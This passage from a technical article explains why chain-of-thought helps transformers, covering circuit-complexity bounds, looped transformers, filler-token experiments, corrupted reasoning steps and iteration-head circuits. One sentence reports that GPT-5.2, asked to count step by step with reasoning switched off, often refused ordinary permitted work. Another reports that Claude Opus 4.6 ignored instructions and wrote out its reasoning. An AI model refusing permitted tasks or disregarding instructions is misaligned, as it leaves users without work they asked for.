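Attention computes averages and not sums, which makes this search difficult. If the machine is at position 3 after 4 steps and again after 10, the averages are 3/4 and 3/10, and these don't match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales vectors. They put the average $x/i$ and the fraction $1/i$ into one vector:

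$$\phi\!\left(\tfrac{x}{i}, \tfrac{1}{i}\right) = \mathrm{layernorm}\!\left(\tfrac{x}{i},\ \tfrac{1}{i},\ -\tfrac{x}{i},\ -\tfrac{1}{i}\right)$$

The rescaling cancels $i$, so both visits to position 3 give the same vector, and an attention head can match them.

Besides averaging hard attention, this construction assumes a mask that stops tokens from attending to themselves and a layer normalisation that can act on selected parts of a vector. Ordinary language models have neither. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, stay closer to real models in one respect, because they round every number to a fixed precision. They prove that with $T$ written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with $T$ gates can. But they allow a different transformer for each input length, with vectors that get longer as the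 input does.

### Tracking swaps among five objects

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and a prompt lists a series of swaps. The question is how the cups stand at the end. A model that writes out its steps can record the arrangement after each swap:

| Positions swapped | Arrangement written |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
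| 3 and 4 | C E D B A |

To write the next line, the model needs only the last arrangement and the next swap. Five cups have 120 arrangements and there are 10 possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case. Attention can retrieve both, and a feed-forward network can look up the new arrangement. The work per step stays the same however long the list of swaps is.

A model that answers immediately can't follow the swaps one at a time, because it would run out of layers. It could instead combine them in pairs, working out the joint effect of the first and second swaps while it does the same for the third and fourth. Each round halves the number of rearrangements left to combine, so 64 swaps take 6 rounds and 1,024 take 10. This is faster, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list.

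Four cups allow a better shortcut that needs only a fixed depth. It relies on a property called solvability, which the rearrangements of five cups lack. Tracking five cups is among the hardest problems in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to $\log n$. If TC0 and NC1 are different, as most researchers believe, no transformer that answers in one pass can track five cups through arbitrarily long lists.

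Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, trained small transformers on a problem of this type with 64 rearrangements. With 8 or 16 written steps, accuracy was 0.8%, about what guessing among 120 arrangements would give. With 32 or 64 steps, it was 100%. Li, Liu and colleagues also trained transformers to combine rearrangements. Their models needed only a few layers when they wrote out steps, but needed many layers or failed when they didn't.

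The theorems don't explain why 16 steps were too few in Xu and Sato's experiment. With 16 steps, each step has to cover four rearrangements, which a transformer with enough layers could do. The failure must therefore come from the size of the models or from how they learned. The models also trained on correct intermediate steps, which makes the task much easier to learn than from answers alone.

### How many steps do particular problems need?

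The classes give only a rough idea of how long a chain of thought has to be. For a problem outside TC0, the number of steps must grow faster than $\log n$, but that could mean slightly more than ten steps or several thousand. Theorists have simplified the transformer further to get sharper bounds.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each attention head attends only to the highest-scoring token. Under this assumption, it proves that computing parity, the median of a list or the middle digit of a product takes a number of chain-of-thought steps at least proportional to the length of the input. For reachability, which asks whether a path connects two points in a network, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as the number of connections. These proofs don't depend on unproved assumptions about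 TC0.

The proof first fixes a small share of the input so that the fixed tokens capture the heads' attention. Each vector then depends on only a few of the remaining input tokens. If the chain of thought is short, fixing a few more tokens determines everything the model writes, including the answer, while most of the input can still vary. But in parity, changing any single bit changes the correct answer, so the model must get some inputs wrong.

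In experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on only every $k$-th intermediate result. The models succeeded with $k$ up to about 3, which fits the idea that one can shorten the chain by a constant factor but not much more.

In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) use a different simplification, which limits the flow of information through the model. If the text is split at any point, what follows can depend on what came before only through a short summary and a few tokens picked out by attention. Because of the causal mask, the summary cannot depend on anything after the split. The limits on the summary and on the number of tokens stay fixed as the text gets longer.

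Under this limit, the number of tokens a model must write to solve majority grows at least in proportion to the input length, because the summary would have to contain a count, which takes more bits as the text grows. The same bound holds for reachability and for finding three numbers that add up to a multiple of a given number. Following a chain of pointers through a list takes only one token per pointer followed, even if the list is much longer.

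The different simplifications disagree about which problems need written steps:

| Problem | Fixed depth | One token per head | Limited information flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | None | Proportional to $n$ | None |
| Majority | None | Proportional to $n$ | Proportional to $n$ |
| Swaps of five objects | More than $\log n$, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Proportional to $n$ | None |

Some entries follow from the general results rather than from a separate theorem for the problem. For example, swap tracking needs no written steps under limited information flow, because seven bits are enough to identify one of 120 arrangements. Swap tracking is the standard example for the depth argument, but it is easy when the limit is on information flow. Whether a theory predicts that a problem needs written steps therefore depends on which feature of a real transformer the theory preserves.

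Tomlinson and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-5.2, a commercial model, using inputs with up to 101 items. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy on majority, triplet matching and reachability soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. On tasks that are easy according to the theory, the model used far fewer tokens, and the number often levelled off. One of these tasks was finding the largest number in a list, which GPT-5.2 did almost perfectly without reasoning.

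The contrast with easy tasks matters because a model might write more about a longer input whether or not it needs to. The majority results are also a problem for the depth argument, since a single majority gate solves the task. But they don't fully support the alternative either. A count up to 101 fits into seven bits, as does the arrangement of five cups, and a large model's vectors contain thousands of numbers. Explaining the failure at this length requires assuming that the model can use only a tiny part of that capacity, which the theory doesn't establish.

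### Written steps compared with reasoning in hidden states

If reasoning steps help by adding sequential computation, a model can take them without writing words. In latent thought, it feeds internal vectors back into the network. A looped transformer, for example, passes all its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token.

Xu and Sato compare the two methods by treating a calculation as a circuit. A chain of thought can work through the circuit gate by gate, so the number of steps it needs is proportional to the circuit's size. A looped transformer can process all the gates at one level together, so its number of loops is proportional to the depth. For any whole number $k \geq 1$, they show that

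$$\mathsf{Loop}(\log^k n) = \mathsf{TC}^k, \qquad \mathsf{CoT}(\log^k n) \subseteq \mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$$

where $\mathsf{TC}^k$ is like TC0 except that the depth may grow in proportion to $\log^k n$. The second result follows from dividing the chain of thought into blocks of $\log n$ steps. Each block stays within TC0, as explained above, so a fixed-depth circuit can replace it.

For the same number of rounds, looping is therefore more powerful, provided that $\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$ and $\mathsf{TC}^k$ really differ. The comparison also lets the vectors get longer as the input grows, which they don't do in a real model. In Xu and Sato's experiments, looped transformers usually needed far fewer rounds:

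| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 rearrangements | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Finding a path in a network | 95.8% | 99.0% | 81.4% | 100% |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% | 99.7% | 47.6% | 82.5% |
| Counting edits between two strings | 72.9% | 90.7% | 80.9% | 94.8% |

Six loops were enough for the rearrangements, which is the number of rounds needed to combine 64 items in pairs. A loop takes more computation than a written step because it recomputes every vector, although Xu and Sato argue that the two take a similar amount of time on modern hardware.

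Written steps have an advantage over latent thought when a problem calls for randomness. A model usually draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so it can try random cases and estimate a total from them. Xu and Sato prove that this lets a chain of thought approximate some counts that latent thought can't, assuming that randomness is necessary for those counts. In their setting, latent thought makes no random choices until it produces an output token. The proof doesn't cover a looped model that receives random numbers at each loop.

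The theorems behind these advantages require only that each step put a useful result where the next pass can use it. The steps don't have to be readable or resemble human reasoning.

### Are the class separations still open?

Without written steps, a transformer with the stated precision provably can't solve any problem outside TC0. This would be no limitation if every problem in P were also in TC0, which Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as an open question in August 2026.

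AI systems have since settled two related questions. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The hypothesis said that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Researchers had widely accepted it and built many other results on it. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* points out that the new algorithm is faster than exponential but not polynomial. It doesn't show that any problem in P can be solved at a fixed depth, so the theorems about chain of thought still hold.

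In November, both companies published Lean proofs that VP and VNP differ. These classes are the counterparts of P and NP for calculations that consist of additions and multiplications. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a statement in Anthropic's paper that P versus NP remains unresolved. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not settle whether P and TC0 differ.

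Existing lower bounds on circuits are still a long way from what such a proof would need. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a result that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found in an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication. By their analysis, the paper's proof implies that checking a list for duplicates takes at least $n(\log n)^a$ gates for some positive $a$, only slightly more than the $n$ items in the list. To separate P from TC0, one would have to show that some problem in P needs more than polynomially many gates at every fixed depth. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) calls this a major open problem even for threshold circuits of depth two. (Threshold gates are a weighted version of majority gates.)

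The separation is therefore still a conjecture, and the fate of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a reminder that widely accepted conjectures can be false. If TC0 turned out to equal P, written steps could still be useful, because the fixed-depth circuits might need vastly more gates than a step-by-step method. The lower bounds of Amiri and colleagues and of Tomlinson and colleagues would still hold for their simplified transformers.

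### What the depth argument leaves unexplained

The theorems about what a transformer can't do hold for all weights, so they can explain failures from the architecture alone. The theorems about what it can do are weaker, because they show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

The theorems also don't specify the input length at which direct answers must fail. They predict failure for long enough lists of swaps, but that could mean 20 swaps or 20,000. The pens problem from the introduction takes one multiplication and one subtraction, which easily fit within a fixed depth. So do most school maths problems, yet written steps help a great deal on them.

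The class theorems also don't explain why, in Sprague and colleagues' results, written steps helped with arithmetic but not, on one dataset, with questions that chain several facts. A problem with four calculations and a question with four linked facts both have a fixed number of steps, so the theorems apply to both in the same way.

Amiri and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why steps help even within TC0. It depends on sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the answer if one flipped them individually. Averaged over all $2^N$ inputs of length $N$, it is

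$$\bar{s} = 2^{-N} \sum_{x} s(x)$$

where $s(x)$ is the sensitivity at input $x$. For parity this is $N$, the highest possible value. Earlier work had shown that transformers can represent such functions on long inputs only with very finely tuned weights, which training rarely finds. Written steps split the task into parts that each depend on only a few tokens.

Under this account, the middle digits of a product should be the hardest because they are the most sensitive. A small transformer trained to multiply 12-digit binary numbers without written steps was much less accurate on those digits than on the ones at either end. But this explanation relies on how models learn as well as on their architecture, so it goes beyond the depth argument.

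Depth also doesn't explain why the phrase "let's think step by step" makes a model start writing steps. The number of layers is the same with and without the phrase, so the difference must come from the weights. A model doesn't always follow a method that its architecture allows, even when instructed to. When Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count ones step by step, it often refused or jumped straight to a wrong total.

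Li, Liu and colleagues also mention the puzzling finding that demonstrations with incorrect reasoning can still improve answers. They take this as a sign that the form of a chain of thought matters at least as much as its content. But their theorem depends on content. In the cups example, one wrong arrangement will normally make all the later ones wrong too. The finding is consistent with the theorem if a model copies only the format of the flawed demonstrations and then writes correct steps for the new question. The depth argument allows for this but gives no reason to expect it.

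Defenders of the argument can reply that it was never meant to explain every gain. It correctly predicts that the gains are concentrated in mathematical and symbolic tasks where results build on one another. But an explanation based on training predicts much the same pattern, because text about mathematics also contains many worked solutions.

Experiments that vary the depth are more informative. If a model combines items in pairs, doubling the length of the input should require only one more round. Xu and Sato found this pattern in looped transformers trained to evaluate arithmetic expressions and find paths in networks, where the number of loops needed for high accuracy grew logarithmically with input length. Together with Li, Liu and colleagues' finding that extra layers can sometimes replace written steps, this is good evidence that depth limits small models trained on such tasks. No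 comparable experiment exists for GPT-5.2. Tomlinson and colleagues could change how much it reasoned but not how many layers it had.

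## Does chain of thought help through its words or through extra computation?

A chain of thought gives a model written information and room for extra computation, both of which it lacks when it answers immediately. In the pen example, once the model has written "84", later passes can read that number instead of working it out again. Each token between the question and the answer also has its own vectors in every layer, and the model may be able to use them to work on the question, even if the token is only a dot.

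Researchers try to separate these explanations by replacing the written steps or introducing errors into them. If the words matter, replacing them with dots should remove the benefit, and a false step should lead to a false answer. If only the extra computation matters, neither change should reduce accuracy. Both explanations predict that rewording the chain will make little difference.

Dots and other filler tokens give the model more vectors to process in parallel. Because they are the same for every question, they can't carry a result from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next, as written steps can. Experiments with filler can therefore show whether a model benefits from more parallel work, but not whether it benefits from a longer calculation, which requires informative words.

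### Early tests with filler tokens

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered chains that a model had already written. If a chain for 5! said that 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120, they could cut it off before the result, change 120 to 100, reword it, or replace it with ellipses. They concluded that neither the extra computation alone nor the particular wording explained the benefit of the chain. In the rewording test, they reworded the beginning of a chain and let the model write the rest. Usually, the longer the reworded part, the more often the model reached its original answer, so the reworded text must have preserved most of what the model needed.

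*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) likewise found no benefit from filler in GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. But these results left open whether transformers can't use filler or the tested models just hadn't learned to.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use dots before its answer for extra computation. They trained a four-layer model to decide whether a list contains three entries that sum to zero when added digit by digit without carrying. The model reached 100% accuracy with the dots but failed without them, even after five times as much training.

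The task suits dots because one can check all the pairs at the same time. In the first layer, each dot can add up a different pair of entries. In the next layer, it can look for a third entry that brings the sum to zero. The answer token then only has to check whether any dot has found one. A list of $n$ entries has

$$\binom{n}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so twelve entries need 66 such checks, but the number of layers stays the same. Pfau and colleagues note that even a polynomial number of dots leaves a transformer within the fixed-depth class TC0.

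The model learned to use the dots only when its training data also included written chains that listed the pair sums in a fixed order. It did not learn this from chains in which later steps depended on earlier results. Ordinary written reasoning is mostly of this second kind, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

### Filler tokens in newer models

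Many newer models benefit from filler without any such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer mathematics problems immediately, but with the numbers from 1 to 300 placed between the problem and the answer. On fairly easy competition problems, this raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.0%.

For this model, the gain came from the filler tokens themselves rather than from Greenblatt telling it in the prompt that the numbers would give it extra space to process the problem. Accuracy was 50.4% when the prompt included the filler without that explanation. It was only 45.8% when the prompt said there would be filler but left it out.

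Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found similar gains in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which allowed them to look inside. They used tasks with clear intermediate results:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one fact | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
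| Add two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

To solve the equations in the example, the model has to double 51 and subtract 21 to get 81, then triple that and subtract 79 to get 164. Dots, counting and the alphabet gave similar gains, but scrambled sequences helped less.

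Filler can disrupt a calculation as well as help it. On adding two facts, filler turned about 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers from wrong to right, but the net gain was small, so it must also have turned about 6% from right to wrong.

Filler placed before the question didn't help on any of these tasks. The computation explanation predicts this, because the causal mask prevents tokens before the question from receiving any information about it. The result also shows that a longer prompt alone isn't enough to produce the gain.

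### What the model computes at the filler tokens

In DeepSeek V3's middle layers, the last token directs up to 15.8% of its attention to the question when there is no filler. Adding filler tokens lowers that share to 3% or 4%, and the last token attends to the filler instead. The filler tokens attend to the question, so information can reach the answer through them.

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what the filler tokens contain. When the model had to recall two numbers and add them, the first number appeared at early filler tokens, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had apparently retrieved the numbers but failed to add them.

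To test whether the model uses this information, they ran pairs of questions that shared an addend but asked about different facts. They took the keys and values at the filler tokens from one run, the donor, and inserted them into the other. This raised the donor question's answer from 96th to 11th among the model's candidate answers, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer.

For the equations, the same operation moved the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. It changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, but to the donor's answer in only 6%, so most changes were damage. The change in rank is better evidence, because random damage would not favour that particular number. The model can still reach an answer in other ways, since its last token can attend to the question directly.

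A more precise transplant targeted one of two facts. Inserting the activations at 50 dots and the few tokens around them moved the donor's answer up 70 places. Inserting only those at the 12 tokens where the logit lens had found the first number moved it up 65 places, while inserting those at the other 41 tokens moved it up 12. The lens had therefore located information that the model uses.

Brauer and colleagues then compared filler with written reasoning on the equations. When DeepSeek V3 answers without either, the intermediate values appear at the last token, with early values in lower layers and later values in higher ones. With 25 dots as filler, the values appear in the same layer order but are spread across the filler tokens. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it.

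This suggests that filler gives the model more room for its ordinary single-pass method, while written steps let it use a different one. Brauer and colleagues don't claim that the two methods are different algorithms, because the comparison covers only one task and uses averaged maps of where values appear. But the result fits the limit on depth, since a calculation can start again from the first layer only if its values are written out.

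### When filler helps without extra work on the question

Filler tokens can raise a model's accuracy even when they do no computation on the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, had Qwen3-235B multiply four-digit numbers without any demonstrations. Adding counting tokens as filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they stopped the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%, though the filler could no longer compute anything about the numbers. It may have helped by changing the positions of later tokens or by giving attention heads other tokens to attend to.

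Having the question first does seem to matter for Claude Opus 4.5. A row of "pause" tokens raised its accuracy on multiplication by 8.9 points when it came after the question, but by only 1.6 points when it came before. This evidence is less direct than the evidence for DeepSeek V3, because nobody outside Anthropic can run transplants on Claude Opus 4.5.

The choice of filler can also change how a model responds. With lists of animals or fruits as filler, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to almost zero because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested spaces, line breaks, dashes and other characters on multiple-choice questions. It reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points, but more than 64 padding tokens severely reduced accuracy in three of the four models. An average over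 filler types could therefore show no effect even if some types help.

### Why the results differ between models and tasks

Baherwani and colleagues placed the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer in thirteen models. One task was nested arithmetic with five to seven operations, and the other was multiplying four-digit numbers. These are some of the results:

| Model | Nested arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
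|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

The table omits the study's largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, because it is unreliable. That model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of cases despite the instructions. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those answers, so the remaining problems were probably the easier ones.

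DeepSeek V3.2 and Sonnet 4.5 had similar accuracy on arithmetic without filler, but only Sonnet gained from adding filler. Accuracy without filler therefore can't explain which models benefit. The task also matters: DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic.

Greenblatt also found almost no gain for DeepSeek V3 on nested arithmetic (16.7% to 18.0%), although the model's accuracy nearly doubled on Brauer and colleagues' equations. One possible reason is that nested arithmetic needs more operations in a row. The equations need about four, which the model may be able to do in one pass if it has enough filler tokens. Nested arithmetic needs up to seven, and filler adds no layers for the extra operations. In multiplication, a model can work out many partial products at the same time. But the Claude models gained on nested arithmetic as well, so this explanation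 holds only if they can do more operations in one pass than DeepSeek V3 can. Varying the number of operations within a single format would test this.

### Repeating the question

Repeating the question adds tokens before the answer, as filler does, but it also lets tokens in the second copy attend to the whole question. In the first copy, the causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones. Any improvement from repetition could therefore come from better representations of the question, extra computation, or both.

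In Greenblatt's tests, filler and repetition of the problem helped Claude Opus 4.5 about equally. Its accuracy on nested arithmetic rose from 46.8% to 58.7% with filler and to 59.8% with ten copies of the problem. Repetition helped GPT-5.2 more than filler did, raising its accuracy from 25.0% to 33.3%, compared with 26.2% for filler. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 53.2% to 68.3% with copies but fell to 31.8% with filler, although the same kind of filler helped it on competition problems.

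Leviathan and colleagues may have found that full stops didn't help because they used mostly older or smaller models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, neither of which gained significantly from filler in Greenblatt's tests. They also told the models to ignore the full stops, but this is unlikely to be the main reason, since Opus 4.5 gained just as much from filler when Greenblatt described it as "distractor tokens".

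Repeating the question adds little when the model can write out its reasoning. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B on five benchmarks. Repetition raised average accuracy by 3.09 points with prompts that required a direct answer, but by only 0.67 points with default prompts. Similarly, in Leviathan and colleagues' tests with step-by-step reasoning, repetition helped significantly in only 5 of 28 cases. Written reasoning seems to provide most of the benefit of repetition, as well as benefits that repetition doesn't.

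### Corrupting a written step

Researchers can also test whether the words matter by introducing an error into them, rather than replacing them with filler. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. In mathematics problems they changed a number or an operator. In other problems they inserted a false claim, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct.

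The model could silently ignore the error, point it out and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu call the last outcome error propagation. It was much more common on benchmarks that the model found harder:

| Benchmark | Gemma's normal accuracy | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

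Error propagation also varied across MMLU subjects, where all questions have the same format, from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between benchmarks, because Jia and Mu used the same kinds of false claim in every subject.

The value for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two people checked a sample of the benchmark's cases that an automatic rule had counted as error propagation, and judged that the model had ignored the error in 40% of them. The rule had misclassified correct answers, mostly ones that were words or letters. In a random sample, the human labels gave values of 24% for BIG-Bench Hard, 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K. The benchmarks stay in the same order, but the differences between them are smaller.

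Since the benchmarks received different types of error, Jia and Mu also tried both types on an easy and a hard arithmetic task. The table gives the rate of error propagation:

| Type of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False claim in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Difficulty matters for both types. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. But the 0.8% figure understates how much the type can matter on a particular task. In the hard arithmetic, a changed number was more than three times as likely as a false claim to lead to a wrong answer, while in counting objects and evaluating logical expressions, it did slightly less harm. An error seems to do the most damage when it affects a value that the rest of the calculation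 needs. The size of the change hardly mattered, since adding one to a number did about as much harm as doubling it.

A wrong step probably does little harm on GSM8K because the question is still in the prompt and the model can work out the correct value again in its next written step. This would explain how the low rate fits with the large gains from written steps that Sprague and colleagues found on the same problems. Jia and Mu's test therefore shows whether the answer depends on one particular step, but not whether the model could do without written steps altogether.

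This would also help explain why late errors did less harm than early ones, since the model has often already written the values it needs by the time a late error appears. Error propagation fell from 33.5% for errors a quarter of the way through the chain to 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through.

### Models trained to reason, and attempts to control the outcome

Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern as Gemma but with higher rates of error propagation, at 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. It was also less accurate than Gemma on all three benchmarks. A weaker model seems to depend more on the content of the chain.

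DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, doesn't fit this rule. Its accuracy was lower than Gemma's on every benchmark, but its error propagation rates were only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu think its training taught it to check its steps. This is plausible, but the model also differs from Gemma in its architecture and original training, and the test included only chains with at least four steps after its thinking segment.

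Jia and Mu also report that this model openly corrected errors more often than Gemma did. That comparison is weak, because whether a continuation is labelled as ignoring or correcting an error depends heavily on the labelling model's instructions. Among the continuations in which Gemma did not follow the error to a wrong answer, the share labelled as ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89% across four sets of instructions. The rate of error propagation does not depend on this distinction.

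Probes on Gemma's activations could predict with 86.2% accuracy whether it would follow an error. To test whether these activations also control the outcome, Jia and Mu added the direction found by a probe to the residual stream while the model was writing. This changed the outcome in none of the 726 cases where Gemma ignored the error, and it had almost no effect where Gemma propagated the error. Adding eight directions at once changed 14 of 57 cases of error propagation. The probes had found information that correlates with the outcome but mostly doesn't determine it, at least when changed by simple addition.

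### Which parts of a chain raise the chance of success?

If a chain helped only by adding room to compute, each additional sentence should make a correct answer more likely or at least not less likely. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, tested how the chance of success changes along the way. For a question $x$ with the correct answer $y^*$, they define the potential of the first part of a chain, $c_{<t}$, as

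$$\mathrm{pot}(c_{<t};\, x) = \Pr\left(y = y^* \mid c_{<t},\, x\right)$$

The potential of a partial chain of thought is the probability that the model reaches the correct answer if it continues from that point. It was estimated by letting the model finish the chain 128 times and calculating the fraction of correct answers. If 32 of the continuations are correct, the potential is 0.25.

On problems from AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, the potential often changed suddenly. It could jump when the model identified a symmetry or found the root of an equation, and drop when the model started on an approach that didn't work. Even among chains that ended in a correct answer, the potential rose steadily in only 15% to 45%, depending on the model. A misleading passage allows as much extra computation as a useful one of the same length, so extra computation can't explain these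 drops.

The passages that raised the potential most were sometimes ones that a person would find easy. When a small Qwen2.5 model worked on a problem about walking speeds, setting up two equations and solving for the speed barely raised the potential. Most of the rise came later, when the model only had to put the speed back into an equation to find the time. The model could already do the first part reliably, so writing it out added little. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a step can be necessary without raising the potential if the model would nearly always write it anyway.

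In other chains, the potential stayed near zero until the end and then jumped. These were mostly lucky guesses, where the model gave the correct answer without deriving it. Late jumps occurred in 20% of the smallest Qwen2.5 model's correct chains, but in none of the correct chains from Qwen3-32B, the largest Qwen model tested. So when a small model solves a hard problem after a long chain, the correct answer is weak evidence that the chain produced it.

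The strongest evidence that the words matter comes from giving one model the beginning of another model's chain of thought. Qwen3-0.6B solved considerably more AIME problems when it continued from the first 20% of a chain by Qwen3-32B. Chains by GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different developer, also helped, though less. The small model could already write a chain of any length, so the improvement must come from what the stronger model had written.

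### How the answer depends on the task and the model

One can estimate how much of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra room by comparing the gain from filler with the gain from written steps. On Greenblatt's competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% with an immediate answer, 51.0% with filler and 90.6% when it could reason in writing. The share of the gain that filler provides is

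$$\frac{51.0 - 45.2}{90.6 - 45.2} \approx 0.13$$

or about one eighth. More filler would not have closed the gap, because accuracy was 51.5% with a count to 1,000 and 50.2% with a count to 3,000. For this model and these problems, most of the benefit requires informative words. This includes any benefit from longer calculations, which filler can't provide.

The share will differ on other tasks. It can be large where a model can do much of the work in parallel or within a few steps, as in DeepSeek V3's equations. It is close to zero for older models that can't use filler.

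Models can solve some problems without filler or written steps, and they can solve more of them as they improve. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* estimates how long a strong high-school student would need for problems that a model gets right half the time when it answers immediately. This time was 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 and had been doubling every nine months. The estimates are rough because Opus 4.5 supplied the students' times. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on the nested arithmetic without filler, although some of its answers may have involved written reasoning that the researchers could not prevent.

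A written chain may have little influence on the answer when a model can already solve the problem in one pass. This may be why Lanham and colleagues found that larger models' answers depended less on their written reasoning on most tasks. The same model can depend on its chain again when the problem is harder, as Gemma did on the multistep arithmetic. Whether the words matter therefore depends on how much of the problem the model can solve without them.

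## What happens inside a model while it writes out its steps?

When an answer depends on a written step, some part of the network has to use that step to compute the next one. Researchers can trace this most completely in small transformers trained on a single task.

### Iteration heads

In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. One task was to track whether the number of ones in a list is odd. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, followed by an end marker, the model writes 1, 1, 0, 1. Each digit it writes is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even.

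The inputs are at positions 1 to 4, the end marker is at position 5, and the written digits start at position 6. Suppose the model has just written its second digit, at position 7. It works out the third like this:

1. The first head attends to the end marker and copies its position, 5.
2. The first feed-forward network computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, the position of the next input.
3. The second head attends to position 3 and copies the input there, which is 1.
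4. The second feed-forward network combines this input with the digit at position 7, also 1, and outputs 0.

If $x_t$ is the input at position $t$ and $s_{t-1}$ is the previous result, the last step computes

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The attention pattern, which Cabannes and colleagues call an iteration head, is the same for any task of this form, and only the rule $F$ changes. In the original circuit, these heads find the next input. The model doesn't have to look up the previous result, because that is the token it is currently processing. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), instead describes the heads as attending to earlier written results.

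When Cabannes and colleagues blocked the first head's attention to the end marker, or the second head's attention to the next input, accuracy fell almost to chance. Accuracy stayed perfect when they blocked all other attention instead. They also took a model that had learned to copy its input and retrained only its last feed-forward network on the odd-or-even task. The retrained model reached 100% accuracy, as we would expect if that network contains the rule and the attention heads only supply its inputs.

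The architecture makes this circuit possible but doesn't require it. A one-layer transformer also learned to write correct steps for the odd-or-even task, so it must have used another method. The training data affected how quickly the circuit formed. Models that learned the task from scratch needed about 1,000 passes through the data, while models that first spent 200 passes on another step-by-step calculation, in which input order matters, needed fewer than 300 in total.

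### A lookup table in the feed-forward networks

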